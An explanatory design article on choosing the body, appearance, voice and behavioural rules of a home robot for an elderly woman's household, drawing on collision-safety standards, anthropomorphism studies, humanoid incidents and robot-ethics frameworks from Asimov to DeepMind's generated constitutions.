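A wheeled robot can still tip if someone pulls on it. If its wheels reach 25 cm from its centre and the woman grabs an arm 1 metre above the floor, a 30 kg robot begins to tip at a pull of about 74 newtons (N), the weight of 7.5 kg. She would easily pull harder than that while pulling herself up from a chair. A 60 kg robot with the same base would not tip until the pull reached about 147 N. If the designer puts most of that weight in the base, so that the centre of mass is 35 cm from the floor, the 60 kg robot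 would release about 206 J in a fall, only slightly more than the legged robot, which weighs half as much.

For a legged robot, low weight is the most dependable protection, since it works even when every sensor and program has failed. But it makes the robot somewhat less useful. Holding a 10 kg basket of wet washing 40 cm in front shifts the combined centre of mass forward by 10 cm for a 30 kg robot, close to the front of its feet, but by only 5 cm for a 70 kg one. A smaller, lighter robot also can't reach as high. Digit 5 can reach 2.2 metres, while a 1.3-metre robot of the same proportions would reach about 1.6, too low for the upper shelves of most kitchen cupboards. The smaller robot would also give little support to someone standing up.

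Agility's chief executive, by contrast, told McKinsey that the successor to the 73 kg Digit would be "a little bit heavier" and lift about double. If InfoCity's figure is right, Digit 5 is 77 percent heavier and lifts 43 percent more. That may be a fair trade for a warehouse, but designers of home robots should take it as a warning about how fast weight grows once lifting becomes the goal.

Padding helps less than it seems to. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the German statutory accident insurers' association DGUV, gives a limit of 130 N for contact between a robot and a worker's forehead. To absorb the small robot's 15 J at the seated woman's head within that limit, even ideal padding would have to compress by 11 cm, and for the 70 kg robot by 1.3 metres. Padding is still worth having for everyday bumps because it spreads the load over a larger area, which reduces the pressure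 on the skin. But DGUV warns that force must be limited as well as pressure, since a soft blow can still overload deeper tissue.

Distance protects people if there is enough of it. The standard calculation for placing a safety sensor, which Ding and colleagues apply to their cell, multiplies the speed of approach by the time the machine needs to stop, and assumes a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If the robot is moving towards the person at 0.5 m/s and needs 1.1 seconds to stop, the two must start at least 2.3 metres apart, before any allowance for the sensor's own limits. A legged robot should also stay at least its own height away, in case it falls. Few living rooms have that much free floor, so to keep its distance in this house, the robot would mostly have to work while the woman is in another room.

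### How fast the robot may touch someone

Even a robot that never falls will bump into people. An established calculation for these collisions comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The specification's limits now also appear in the 2025 version of the main standard for industrial robot systems. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the calculation step by step.

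The model has two masses and a spring. The robot's effective mass $m_R$ (the part of its mass that takes part in the collision) moves at speed $v$ towards a part of the body with effective mass $m_H$, and the soft tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness $k$. The tissue is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. The kinetic energy lost by then is stored in the tissue, and for a force $F$ the tissue holds $F^2/2k$. Putting the two equal gives

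$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}$$

If $F_{\max}$ is the largest force that part of the body may take, the highest permitted speed is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

For the chest, DGUV gives a force limit of 140 N for steady pressure, doubled to 280 N for a brief impact, and a stiffness of 25 N/mm. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load. A 30 kg robot carrying a 5 kg basket therefore counts as 20 kg. Assume also that 40 kg of the woman's body moves with her chest. Then, with the stiffness as 25,000 N/m,

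$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{25{,}000}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{40}} \approx 0.48 \text{ m/s}$$

This holds only if she can move back when the robot hits her. If she can't, because she is against a wall or sitting in a high-backed chair, Zanella and colleagues recommend dropping the $1/m_H$ term and using the steady limit of 140 N, which lowers the speed to 0.20 m/s.

| What hits her chest | Effective mass | She can move back | She is pinned |
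|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg arm holding a 1 kg jug | 3 kg | 1.06 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| 30 kg robot with a 5 kg basket | 20 kg | 0.48 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 70 kg robot with a 5 kg basket | 40 kg | 0.40 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

The rule of counting half the moving mass suits an arm on a fixed base better than a robot whose whole body is moving. Counting all 35 kg of the smaller robot and its basket lowers its two limits to 0.41 and 0.15 m/s. Zanella and colleagues note that the rule is often too cautious for arms but permits too much speed in some postures.

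The robot's safe speed also depends on what it is holding. DGUV limits the pressure on the breastbone to 120 N/cm², or 240 N/cm² in a brief impact. If the robot carries scissors with a tip of 0.1 cm², the brief-impact limit allows only 24 N, and the smaller robot would have to slow to about 4 cm per second. It makes more sense for the robot to carry scissors closed and in a box. The 2025 standard reflects this problem by no longer treating a robot as collaborative in itself, only a particular use of it.

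### Why limits for workers may not protect her or the child

The pressure limits come from tests on 100 healthy adults, who reported when pressure began to hurt. DGUV set each limit at the third quartile, so about three-quarters of the volunteers would have felt some pain at that pressure. The force limits, which the chest calculation uses, come from a review of 180 published sources and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues) describes most of the limits in the specification as preliminary. DGUV's guidance covers industrial robots but not household ones.

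An 82-year-old's ribs break more easily than a factory worker's, and if she takes a blood thinner, a modest bump can bruise her badly. The permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force, so if her chest can take only half as much force, the 30 kg robot must stay below 0.24 m/s, or 0.10 m/s when she is pinned. The one-half figure is a guess, and a designer would need medical advice to replace it.

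Knocking her over is a bigger worry than injuring her ribs. Suppose she weighs 60 kg and her weight acts about 10 cm in front of her heels. A steady push of about 49 N at chest height, 1.2 metres up, will tip her backwards unless she steps back. The limit for steady pressure on the chest is nearly three times that. DGUV says that a robot must not knock the operator over, but its table of limits was not meant to determine how hard a robot may push a frail person who is standing.

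The formula is more obviously wrong for the child. A smaller $m_H$ raises the permitted speed, because a light body is pushed aside more easily. With 10 kg in place of 40, the limit for the 30 kg robot rises from 0.48 to 0.69 m/s. A sensible designer would ignore this result, because the formula still uses an adult's force limit and stiffness.

The child's face is also at about the height of a basket in the robot's arms. DGUV limits force on an adult face to 65 N, with no extra allowance for brief impacts, and wants system designers to rule out contact with the head. If the child's head were against a wall, the adult values would limit the 30 kg robot to about 5 cm per second. The robot should therefore stop when the child comes in, even if it can move very slowly.

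Some designers may want a stricter starting point than the workers' limits. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft report on contact between people and machines in general, has limits of 44 N and 120 N for brief impacts, depending on the kind of contact. Under the 44 N limit, the 30 kg robot could approach the woman at no more than 8 cm per second. That would make it almost useless in any room she is in, which is a reasonable argument for having it do the chores in other rooms.

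### Agility's design for working near people

Agility's Digit 5 is the most developed attempt to let a legged humanoid work close to people. Agility kept earlier Digits behind barriers in case they fell on someone, as its co-founder Jonathan Hurst explains in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*. Barriers take up space, and customers don't want 150 robots each behind its own plexiglass walls, as Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

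Digit 5 detects people with cameras and other vision-based sensors. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, it moves aside or waits when someone is some way off, and folds its legs to sit when someone comes very close. It can also step back, and it gives light and sound signals before it moves. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, contrasts Digit 5 with robots that switch off and need restarting.

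A seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall, but sitting down only helps if the robot notices the person in time. Wheeled warehouse robots stop when somebody gets too close. Melonee Wise, speaking for Agility on safety in Tech Briefs, explained that this method doesn't simply carry over to humanoids, because they must keep balancing and their work involves making contact with things. A home robot, for example, has to come within arm's reach to hand someone a folded towel.

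Agility is still assembling its safety case for Digit 5 and hasn't yet shown how often the robot fails to detect a person. The international standard for such robots is still in committee, and the first customers get access in the first half of 2027. Digit 5 is an industrial machine that costs about $200,000, and Diez says that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". According to Claims Journal, legged robots remain less predictable and riskier around people than wheeled ones.

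### Injuries and near misses

The best-known injury from a humanoid happened on 1 June 2026 at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. A robot, probably a Unitree G1, was performing martial-arts moves close to a group of children, with no clear barrier between them, when it kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that his mother said he was not seriously harmed, and that nobody has established why the kick hit him. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reported that his parents went to the police and that critics faulted the attraction for not apologising. His mother also complained that staff were slow to react, according to a *Shanghai Daily* report quoted in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

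A month earlier, at a school sports day in the same region, a robot tripped, fell and went on throwing kung-fu kicks from the ground while the performers around it backed away. NDTV mentioned no injuries. The robot may have been playing back a recorded routine without checking whether it was still standing, though that is a guess. Such a check would be easy to add and useful, because cutting the power is safe again once a robot is lying on the floor with nobody underneath it.

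The same database also lists an injury by a wheeled robot, a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall in July 2016. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these cases without knowing how many hours robots spend among the public. But in both Xinjiang cases people were within reach of a robot's legs moving at full speed, and a rope barrier a few metres from the robot would have protected them whatever caused the accidents.

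If the 30 kg robot falls and ends up across the woman with half its weight on her chest, it presses with 147 N, just over the limit for steady pressure. A 70 kg robot in the same position would press with 343 N. DGUV requires that a trapped worker can always get free, for instance with a switch that releases the brakes. In the house, someone lying under the robot would have to be able to reach that switch, and the daughter would need to know about it too. If the robot falls by itself in the hall, the woman will probably try to pick it up. It should get up on its own or stay down, and either way tell her to leave it alone.

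### A body for this household

For the three jobs, the better choice is a wheeled robot about 1.3 metres tall, with most of its weight in a wide base. At 60 kg it would stay upright through most pulls on its arm, and the emergency stop could simply cut the power and lock the wheels. Soft covers would go over the arms and the front edge of the base. With a basket its effective mass would be 35 kg, so the workers' limits would allow about 0.4 m/s near the woman when she can step back and 0.15 m/s when she can't, and a careful company would go lower. The motors and brakes need to enforce the speed limit even if the planner sets a higher speed. At 0.15 m/s the robot takes almost half a minute to cross a 4-metre room, which hardly matters if it does the washing while she watches television next door.

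The wheeled robot is less impressive than a walking one, and some buyers will want legs. Legs would make more sense in a house with the washing machine in the cellar, where the wheeled robot couldn't do the laundry. The company should check for this before selling the robot.

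## Choosing the appearance and manner

The wheeled robot for the 82-year-old's house still needs a face, a voice and a name. These choices affect safety because people judge what a robot can do from its looks, usually before seeing it do anything. If the woman thinks the robot can hold her weight, she will pull on its arm.

Human-likeness is the degree to which a robot's looks, voice and behaviour resemble a person's. To measure looks, researchers often use a database that scores robots from 0 to 100 on features such as skin, hair, clothing, face and limbs. Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, scores about 10. Nao, a small two-legged robot, scores 46. Nadine, which could pass for a real woman in a photograph, scores 97.

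### What people expect from a human shape

The usual argument for making robots human-like is that people take to them more readily. Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch tested this in a 2021 meta-analysis in *Science Robotics* that pooled 187 effect sizes from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but they did not make people feel safer, raise their empathy or improve performance on the task. They helped most consistently where the robot's job was social, which laundry is not.

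A drawback of a human-like appearance is that people also credit the robot with a mind. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 British adults a picture of one of the three robots above and described it as a household helper. Participants then wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for actions such as hanging out the washing. The more human-like the robot, the more often they mentioned what it knew, wanted or noticed. One participant wrote that "the robot wants to look after the user's health". Most explanations mentioned such mental states even for the Toyota machine, so a plain design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Participants rarely mentioned feelings.

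In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) draw on findings like these to argue that a robot's appearance should match its real ability. Their framework treats this as a social demand on a humanoid, alongside physical, cognitive and ethical ones. A robot that looks very capable leads people to expect sophisticated judgement. When it falls short, they may lose trust quickly, stop using it or misuse it. People underuse a robot that looks less capable than it is.

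In this house, overestimating the robot is worse than underestimating it. The woman may break a hip if she overestimates it, whereas underestimating it only means she picks up a towel that it could have picked up for her. So where the designer can't match looks to ability exactly, the robot should look slightly less capable than it is.

### UBTech's lifelike companions

The Chinese maker UBTech took the opposite course with the U1, a companion robot launched in the summer of 2026. *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026) describes the launch as part of a wider push by technology firms beyond industrial robots. The U1 has silicone skin, realistic hair and 88 motorised joints that let it blink, smile and tilt its head. It comes in a 183 cm male version and a 168 cm female version, and costs 119,800 to 990,000 yuan (about $17,700 to $146,000).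 Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026) reports that it also has microphones, cameras in its eyes and sensors in its chest.

The Indian Express' *UBTech brings companion robots closer to consumers with new U1 humanoid series* reports that UBTech's case rests on the growing number of older people in China who live alone. The company claims that the U1 recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90 percent accuracy. The robot can offer supportive conversation when its owner seems unhappy, and it keeps personal data encrypted on the device. This case has some force for a companion. The U1's whole job is conversation, so an expressive face helps it in a way that it wouldn't help a robot that carries washing.

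But the rest of the body suggests abilities that the U1 lacks. It walks only on flat indoor floors, can't manage stairs and does no household chores, according to The Free Press Journal's *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion*. Standing beside the woman's chair, it looks like a healthy adult whose arm she could take, but the female version weighs only 35 kg. If the male version toppled towards her, its top would be moving at 4.3 m/s when it reached her head, according to the falling-rod model used to choose the body, compared with 1.7 m/s for a robot 1.3 metres tall. Even at 90 percent accuracy, one in ten of its readings of her mood would be wrong, and she couldn't tell which from its sympathetic face.

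UBTech counted more than 13,000 orders at launch, more than twice the number of humanoids Unitree shipped in 2025. However, buyers could reserve one with a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan, 2.5 percent of the cheapest model's price, so some orders may reflect curiosity. According to Infostart's *Többé nem sci-fi* (2026), UBTech planned to deliver them all by the end of 2026 and expects the Chinese market for very lifelike humanoids to grow from tens of billions of yuan to thousands of billions by 2036. Liu and colleagues, however, write that the industry was forced towards stylised designs by a backlash against lifelike robots such as Geminoid, a copy of a real man, and Sophia, whose expressive face led people to overrate simple scripts. The U1 suggests that this is at least an exaggeration.

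Some versions of the U1 may copy a particular person's face and voice. A human-like look raises two separate questions: whether it is deceptive in itself, and whether the robot can do what its looks suggest.

### The uncanny valley

The best-known objection to lifelike robots is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori suggested that people warm to a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it looks almost human but they can still tell the difference. Their reaction then turns sharply negative, and recovers only when they can no longer tell. This drop and recovery form the valley on a graph of affinity against human-likeness. Mori also thought that movement would strengthen the reaction.

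Later tests support the rise in the uncanny valley graph better than the drop. A meta-analysis, *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, combined 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. People responded more positively to robots as human likeness increased from low to medium levels. Too few of the studies used highly human-like robots to show whether the drop exists. Individual experiments disagree. In one, people preferred toy robots and humanoids even to real humans, which would mean the graph drops and doesn't rise again. In another, they liked an android (a robot built to pass for a person) as much as a human.

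Most of this research used pictures or videos, so it couldn't show whether the feeling wears off. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015) had Japanese students meet a robot face to face three times, for a short chat and then two mock job interviews. Half met the android Geminoid HI-2 and half Robovie R2, a machine-like robot with a head and arms. The robot was either friendly or dismissive in the interviews. The analysis covered 58 students.

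Participants rated Geminoid eerier than Robovie, at 3.31 against 3.01 on a five-point scale. Eeriness fell for both robots, from 3.25 after the first meeting to 3.11 after the third, but the drop was small and only marginally significant, and the gap between them stayed about the same. The whole procedure took about an hour, so it gives a designer little evidence of how people would feel after months with a robot at home. The researchers also gave Geminoid a childlike voice and jerky movements to make it seem uncanny. An android whose voice and movements better matched its appearance might do better.

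Students liked the friendly Robovie more than the dismissive one (4.15 against 3.26), whereas Geminoid's manner made no significant difference to how much they liked it. The evidence that manner affected the two robots differently is again marginal, but it suggests that people can come to like a plain robot if it behaves well. Good behaviour costs less than silicone skin and can be improved with a software update.

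### Whether people do what the robot tells them

The robot's third job is to remind the woman about her pills, so it matters whether a human-like look makes people more likely to comply. Two sets of experiments seem to have opposite results.

*A study on the influence of service robots' level of anthropomorphism* (Abdi, Tojib and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments set in a virtual hotel lobby, where a concierge recommended sights to tourists. In one experiment, 168 Americans watched videos in which the concierge was either a tablet or an android, then rated how likely they were to follow its advice. The average was 5.48 out of 7 for the tablet and 5.95 for the android, and it made no difference whether the concierge used speech or text. In another experiment, the android also scored higher than Pepper, a stylised humanoid, by 5.97 to 5.19. But when the researchers compared the android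 and Pepper again with 122 people, the scores were 5.64 and 5.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They still found an indirect effect, in which participants attributed more of a mind to the android, found it more persuasive for that reason, and were then more willing to follow its advice. This is weaker evidence than a direct difference would be.

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) measured what people did rather than what they expected to do. Sixty students and 91 US Air Force cadets practised finding vehicles in blurry radar images, with a coach beside them or, for half the students, on a video screen. When participants asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them up to four times to keep practising, in increasingly strong terms adapted from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The table shows how long they carried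 on after first asking to move on.

| Coach | Human-likeness score | Students | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 21.5 min | 27.6 min |
| Nao | 46 | 9.6 min | 8.8 min |
| Baxter, about 1.8 m tall | 27 | not used | 7.8 min |
| Modified Roomba vacuum | below 1 | 9.8 min | 11.4 min |

Both groups obeyed the human far longer than any robot. Neither the robot's size nor its human-likeness made a significant difference.

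The two sets of results are compatible if a robot gains extra influence only when it is very lifelike. The concierge experiments included an android with a human face and voice but no human, while the coaching experiments included a human but no robot that scored above 46. People might therefore obey a human most, an android somewhat less and all other robots about equally. Haring and colleagues list the lack of a lifelike robot as a limitation. They also gave all the robots the same synthetic voice, which may have led participants to think the robots had similar minds.

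The requests also differed. Agreeing to visit a recommended sight in an imaginary city takes no effort, while going through more radar images takes time and is boring. Several participants complained that the coach's feedback didn't help them learn, and people may forgive a human for this more readily than a machine.

The coaching experiments could also have missed a small effect. The android's lead over the tablet was about 0.4 of a standard deviation. With 20 to 27 people per robot, a difference of that size would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. But both groups carried on slightly longer for the Roomba than for Nao, so there is no sign of a missed advantage for human-likeness. Testing an android as the coach would help settle the question.

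The striking result for the pill reminders is that people gave about ten minutes to a vacuum cleaner with a voice. To persuade people, a robot evidently needs persistence and a role given to it by somebody in charge, but not a human face. So the robot should repeat the dispenser's alarm once, in the same words, and never tell the woman that something is essential. A more persuasive robot would help her only when the reminder is right, and it would persuade her just as well when the reminder is wrong.

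### The face

Liu and colleagues sort robots into four classes by how they express themselves: lights and sounds, a face on a screen, moving mechanical features, and synthetic skin with fine expressions. Each step towards realism can make social cues clearer, but it adds weight, energy use and maintenance, and raises the chance of misleading people. A robot with no face doesn't show where its attention is, and several people in the University of Washington's picture studies found the blank face off-putting.

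A simple face may be enough. In *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2026) showed 218 Chinese students pictures of home robots with a screen for a face. Robots with a face of lines and circles scored 4.94 for affinity, and those with a detailed animated woman's face scored 3.87. Giving the robot a human-like upper body instead of a rounded box made no significant difference overall, though it reduced the dislike of the detailed face. The reactions of students aged 18 to 25 to pictures are weak evidence of how a woman of 82 would react to a robot in her home, but a face made of a few thick lines would also be easier to see with weak eyesight.

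Small details of a robot's face can lead people to trust it more than it has earned. *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (Barrow and Moore, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 32 people played an investment game with a robot head that projected eight different faces. They decided how many tokens to give the robot, knowing that it would receive a multiple of them and could return any number. They rated faces with round eyes as more trustworthy than faces with narrow eyes, and gave them more tokens. The researchers had expected large eyes to help as well, because people tend to trust faces with babyish features, but participants called the large ones "alien in appearance". Nobody learned how much the robot gave back, so the extra trust wasn't based on its conduct.

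The example robot therefore gets a drawn face on a matt screen, with two small round eyes, thin eyebrows and no moving lips. It has only four expressions, each showing a fact about the robot. The eyes are open when the cameras are on, closed when the cameras are off, and pointed where the robot is about to go. The eyebrows tilt when it hasn't understood a request. Chen and colleagues' drawn faces included an upset one, which this robot shouldn't have because it has nothing to be upset about.

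### Height and apparent age

According to Liu and colleagues, people expect adult competence from an adult-sized humanoid, while a small, childlike one seems less competent and easier to approach. At 1.3 metres, the height chosen for safety, the robot's size suggests more modest abilities. Its face is also level with the woman's when she sits down, so it doesn't loom over her. Liu and colleagues recommend placing cameras 1.5 to 1.7 metres up, for a view like a person's. The smaller robot will see less of the kitchen worktops, but that hardly matters because it works mainly with floors and laundry baskets.

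A childlike look may lead the four-year-old to see the robot as a playmate, and she may already want to ride on it. The robot should stay small but avoid big eyes, a squeaky voice and toy colours. It should look roughly like a dull, grown-up appliance with a face.

### Voice and gender

Speech lets the woman use the robot with her hands full and without her glasses. It also suggests that the robot can hold a conversation and has a mind. In the tablet experiment, Abdi and colleagues found that a speaking concierge seemed to have more of a mind than one that used text. The size of that effect is unclear because the paper prints identical averages for the effects of voice and of the android's body, which can't be right given its other statistics.

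The robot's voice should also fit its body, because a mismatch can seem eerie. It should sound synthetic, adult and unhurried, and be fairly low because hearing usually fails first at high pitches. The robot's words should also appear on the screen. It should give reasons that refer to real events, such as "The dispenser alarm has gone off", and avoid "I was worried you'd forgotten".

Designers often make service robots female. Chen and colleagues gave their detailed face long brown hair, citing earlier research in which people found female robots friendlier. But Abdi and colleagues note that the influence of gender varies between studies and with the user's attitudes. A female robot may also lead the family to expect the patience and attentiveness they would expect of a woman in that role. Such expectations are unfair to women, and they don't describe the robot accurately. A voice pitched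 between the typical male and female ranges, with no hair or figure, avoids most of these problems. The woman will probably call the robot "he" or "she" anyway, and nobody needs to correct her.

### Clothing and name

Clothes make a robot look more human and can suggest qualifications. A nurse's tunic would be the worst choice because it would encourage her to ask the robot about her tablets. The robot's soft covers can take the place of clothes. They should be washable, tight enough not to catch in the wheels, and in a colour that stands out against the carpet so that she doesn't trip over the robot.

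A name makes the robot easier to call, but a name with a life story could make it seem like a person. In *Feeling with a robot*, Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023) tested this online with 180 people. Some read about "Charlie", who was always friendly and had enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends. Others read a technical description. They then worked with either the humanoid Pepper or an industrial arm. Neither the story nor the robot's looks had a significant effect on empathy, and a follow-up analysis suggested that a person's own tendency to humanise things matters more. Owners of robot vacuums name them, and one called theirs "my BABY", so a company can't prevent attachment by withholding a name.

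It can still choose a name that describes the job. "Porter" would do if nobody in the family has that name. A porter carries things and doesn't nurse anyone, and the word is short and easy to say. If she prefers another name, she should be able to change it.

### Gaze and gesture

A robot that turns its head before it moves shows people where it is going, so they don't have to watch it all the time. Liu and colleagues consider gaze, posture and the way a robot approaches people more important than a realistic face. The example robot's head should turn about a second before its wheels do. Moving slowly and keeping well away from people also signal caution, and the speed limits near the woman already require slow movement.

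A robot's gaze can mislead people when its visible eyes and its cameras are in different places. If the cameras could see behind the robot, it would film a person there while seeming to look away. The cameras should therefore sit beside the drawn eyes and face the same way. The sensors in the base that keep the robot from hitting people can measure distance without recording pictures.

It is less clear that the robot should nod. Students liked Robovie partly for its friendly nods and murmurs, but a hidden operator chose when it made them. A robot that nods at every pause looks as if it understands when it may not. It is better for the robot to repeat the request ("Towels, to the bathroom") and wait, so that the woman can catch a mistake before the robot sets off.

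The company can check these choices cheaply by adapting Kopecka and Such's method. It could show a full-size model to 20 people about her age and ask what they would let it do for them. If several say it could help them out of a chair, the arms look too strong and the designer should change them. If none do, the true share of people who would expect this help could still be as high as 15 percent (three divided by 20), so the wide, heavy base must still keep the robot from tipping when someone grabs the arm.

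## Writing the rules

People will ask the wheeled robot for things that no job list covers, so its planner needs rules for handling those requests. These can form a robot constitution, a set of behavioural rules written in ordinary sentences. This has only recently become possible. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that in 2009 roboticists dismissed the idea of building Isaac Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English.

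### Asimov's laws and how they fail

Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to hurt people, and also to stand by and do nothing while they come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

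"Runaround" is about a failure of the laws. A robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch a fuel that the humans on Mercury need, but something at the fuel pool is dangerous to it. Close to the pool the Third Law pushes it away, and further off the Second Law pulls it back, so it circles where the two balance. It stops circling only when a man deliberately walks into the same danger and the First Law outweighs everything else. The laws act as weights in this story. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have gone in and might have been destroyed before it could bring anything back. The humans needed a robot that would return and report that it couldn't do the job, and none of the three laws requires that.

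Sermanet and colleagues point out that a robot following the First Law strictly might refuse to perform a life-saving operation, because cutting into a patient injures them. An amendment telling the robot to minimise harm would let it operate. But it would then have to predict and compare harms, which is much harder than avoiding an obvious injury. It could also hurt one person for the sake of another.

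For a home robot, the worst part of the First Law is the duty not to allow harm through inaction. In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) ask how a robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm. The 82-year-old woman might trip on a rug, skip lunch or go out without a coat, and the robot would have a reason to interfere each time. She couldn't order it to leave her alone, because the First Law outranks obedience.

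Deleting the inaction clause doesn't work either. In a 1947 story by Asimov, engineers leave it out of some robots because the ordinary ones keep dragging people away from brief, harmless doses of radiation. A character explains that a robot without the clause could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then let it fall. So the humanoid needs some duty to act, but a much narrower one than Asimov's.

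### A robot that had to save others

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, built a robot designed to obey the inaction clause. It carries a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which Winfield calls a consequence engine. Every half second, the engine simulates about 30 possible next actions and scores the likely results from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous). If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is safest for the human, even if it risks a collision.

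*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes the trials. One small robot had the consequence engine, and another stood in for a human walking towards a hole, represented by a marked-off area. The first robot intercepted the "human" in every run.

The researchers then added a second "human", also heading for the hole. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although there was clearly time to save one. The videos showed it setting off towards one, then turning towards the other, by which time it was too late for both. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the engine ran continuously, so the robot could change its decision every half second. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the outcome also depended on noise and on which "human" moved first.

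The robot saved 22 of the 66 "humans" in these runs. If it had tossed a coin and stuck with the result, it would have saved at least 33, assuming that there was always time to save one. Winfield's team had left out any rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists should write it and partly because they wanted a balanced dilemma. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had dealt with this in the novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and doesn't reconsider. The same fault could appear in a house without any emergency. If the woman and her daughter ask for different things, a robot that keeps switching between their requests could finish neither, leaving a laundry basket in the hall.

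Winfield later worked with Dieter Vanderelst to put all three laws into a humanoid robot. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes how the robot's engine penalized any predicted violation, most heavily for the First Law and least for the Third. If the planned action scored badly, the engine interrupted it and set new goals. It ruled actions out instead of proposing what the robot should do in general. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two earlier efforts, one of them Winfield's own, that had given real robots even limited moral principles. In 2025 Winfield wrote that no ethical robots existed in the real world.

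### Rules for the people who make robots

Winfield also helped to write rules of a different kind. In 2010 two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held a meeting of people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. Boden and colleagues, who drafted the resulting principles, think Asimov's biggest mistake was to address the robots. A robot is a tool, so the rules should bind the people who design, sell and use it. In short, the five principles are:

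1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are responsible for what robots do, and should design and operate them to comply with the law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Makers should not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, and anyone should be able to find out what a robot really is.
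5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The commentary on the second principle describes a situation much like the example household's. A care robot might usefully collect information about a vulnerable person around the clock and send it to a hospital, but the designer must weigh this against the person's privacy and right to control their own life, including the right to refuse treatment. For the fifth principle, the group suggests a register of robots like the one for cars.

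In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls striking agreement among the academics that the greatest moral hazard was how readily people identify with robots. Companies and governments could exploit this by presenting a robot as responsible for people's lives. In *EPSRC principles of robotics*, Boddington (2016) suggests that the principles may need to separate the ethics of designing a robot from the ethics of using it. In the example household, the company designs the robot but the daughter may set it up, and she could do harm with a well-designed robot by using it to watch her mother.

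Two American engineers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, proposed three laws of their own in 2009. The first is that people may not deploy a robot unless the system of robot and humans meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second is that a robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles. The third is that a robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly. Woods complained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that the popular view of robots had always been "anti-people, pro-robot".

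The second of these laws is the most useful for a household robot. Asimov's robots obey any human, but Murphy and Woods would have a robot ignore a hacker and ask for confirmation when someone exceeds their authority. The robot can then respond differently to the same request from a four-year-old and from her mother.

Placing duties on makers doesn't settle what the robot should do when the woman refuses her pills. The company still has to write rules for that, but it can't blame the robot for following them badly.

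### Generating a constitution from pictures

Instead of starting from broad laws, Sermanet and colleagues generate a constitution from many specific situations.

**Generating dangerous scenes.** The process starts with ordinary images of homes and offices from videos recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model proposes a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator makes the change. Gemini then writes several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Context matters because picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler.

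**Writing the rules.** At the same time, Gemini writes rules that would forbid the bad instructions and allow the good ones. One of the chainsaw rules is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The method can also use injury reports, and the researchers had Gemini turn 338,265 cases from American emergency departments in 2023 into safety questions. In the published tests, though, the rules for robots came only from the pictures, and the questions from the injury reports were used to test those rules.

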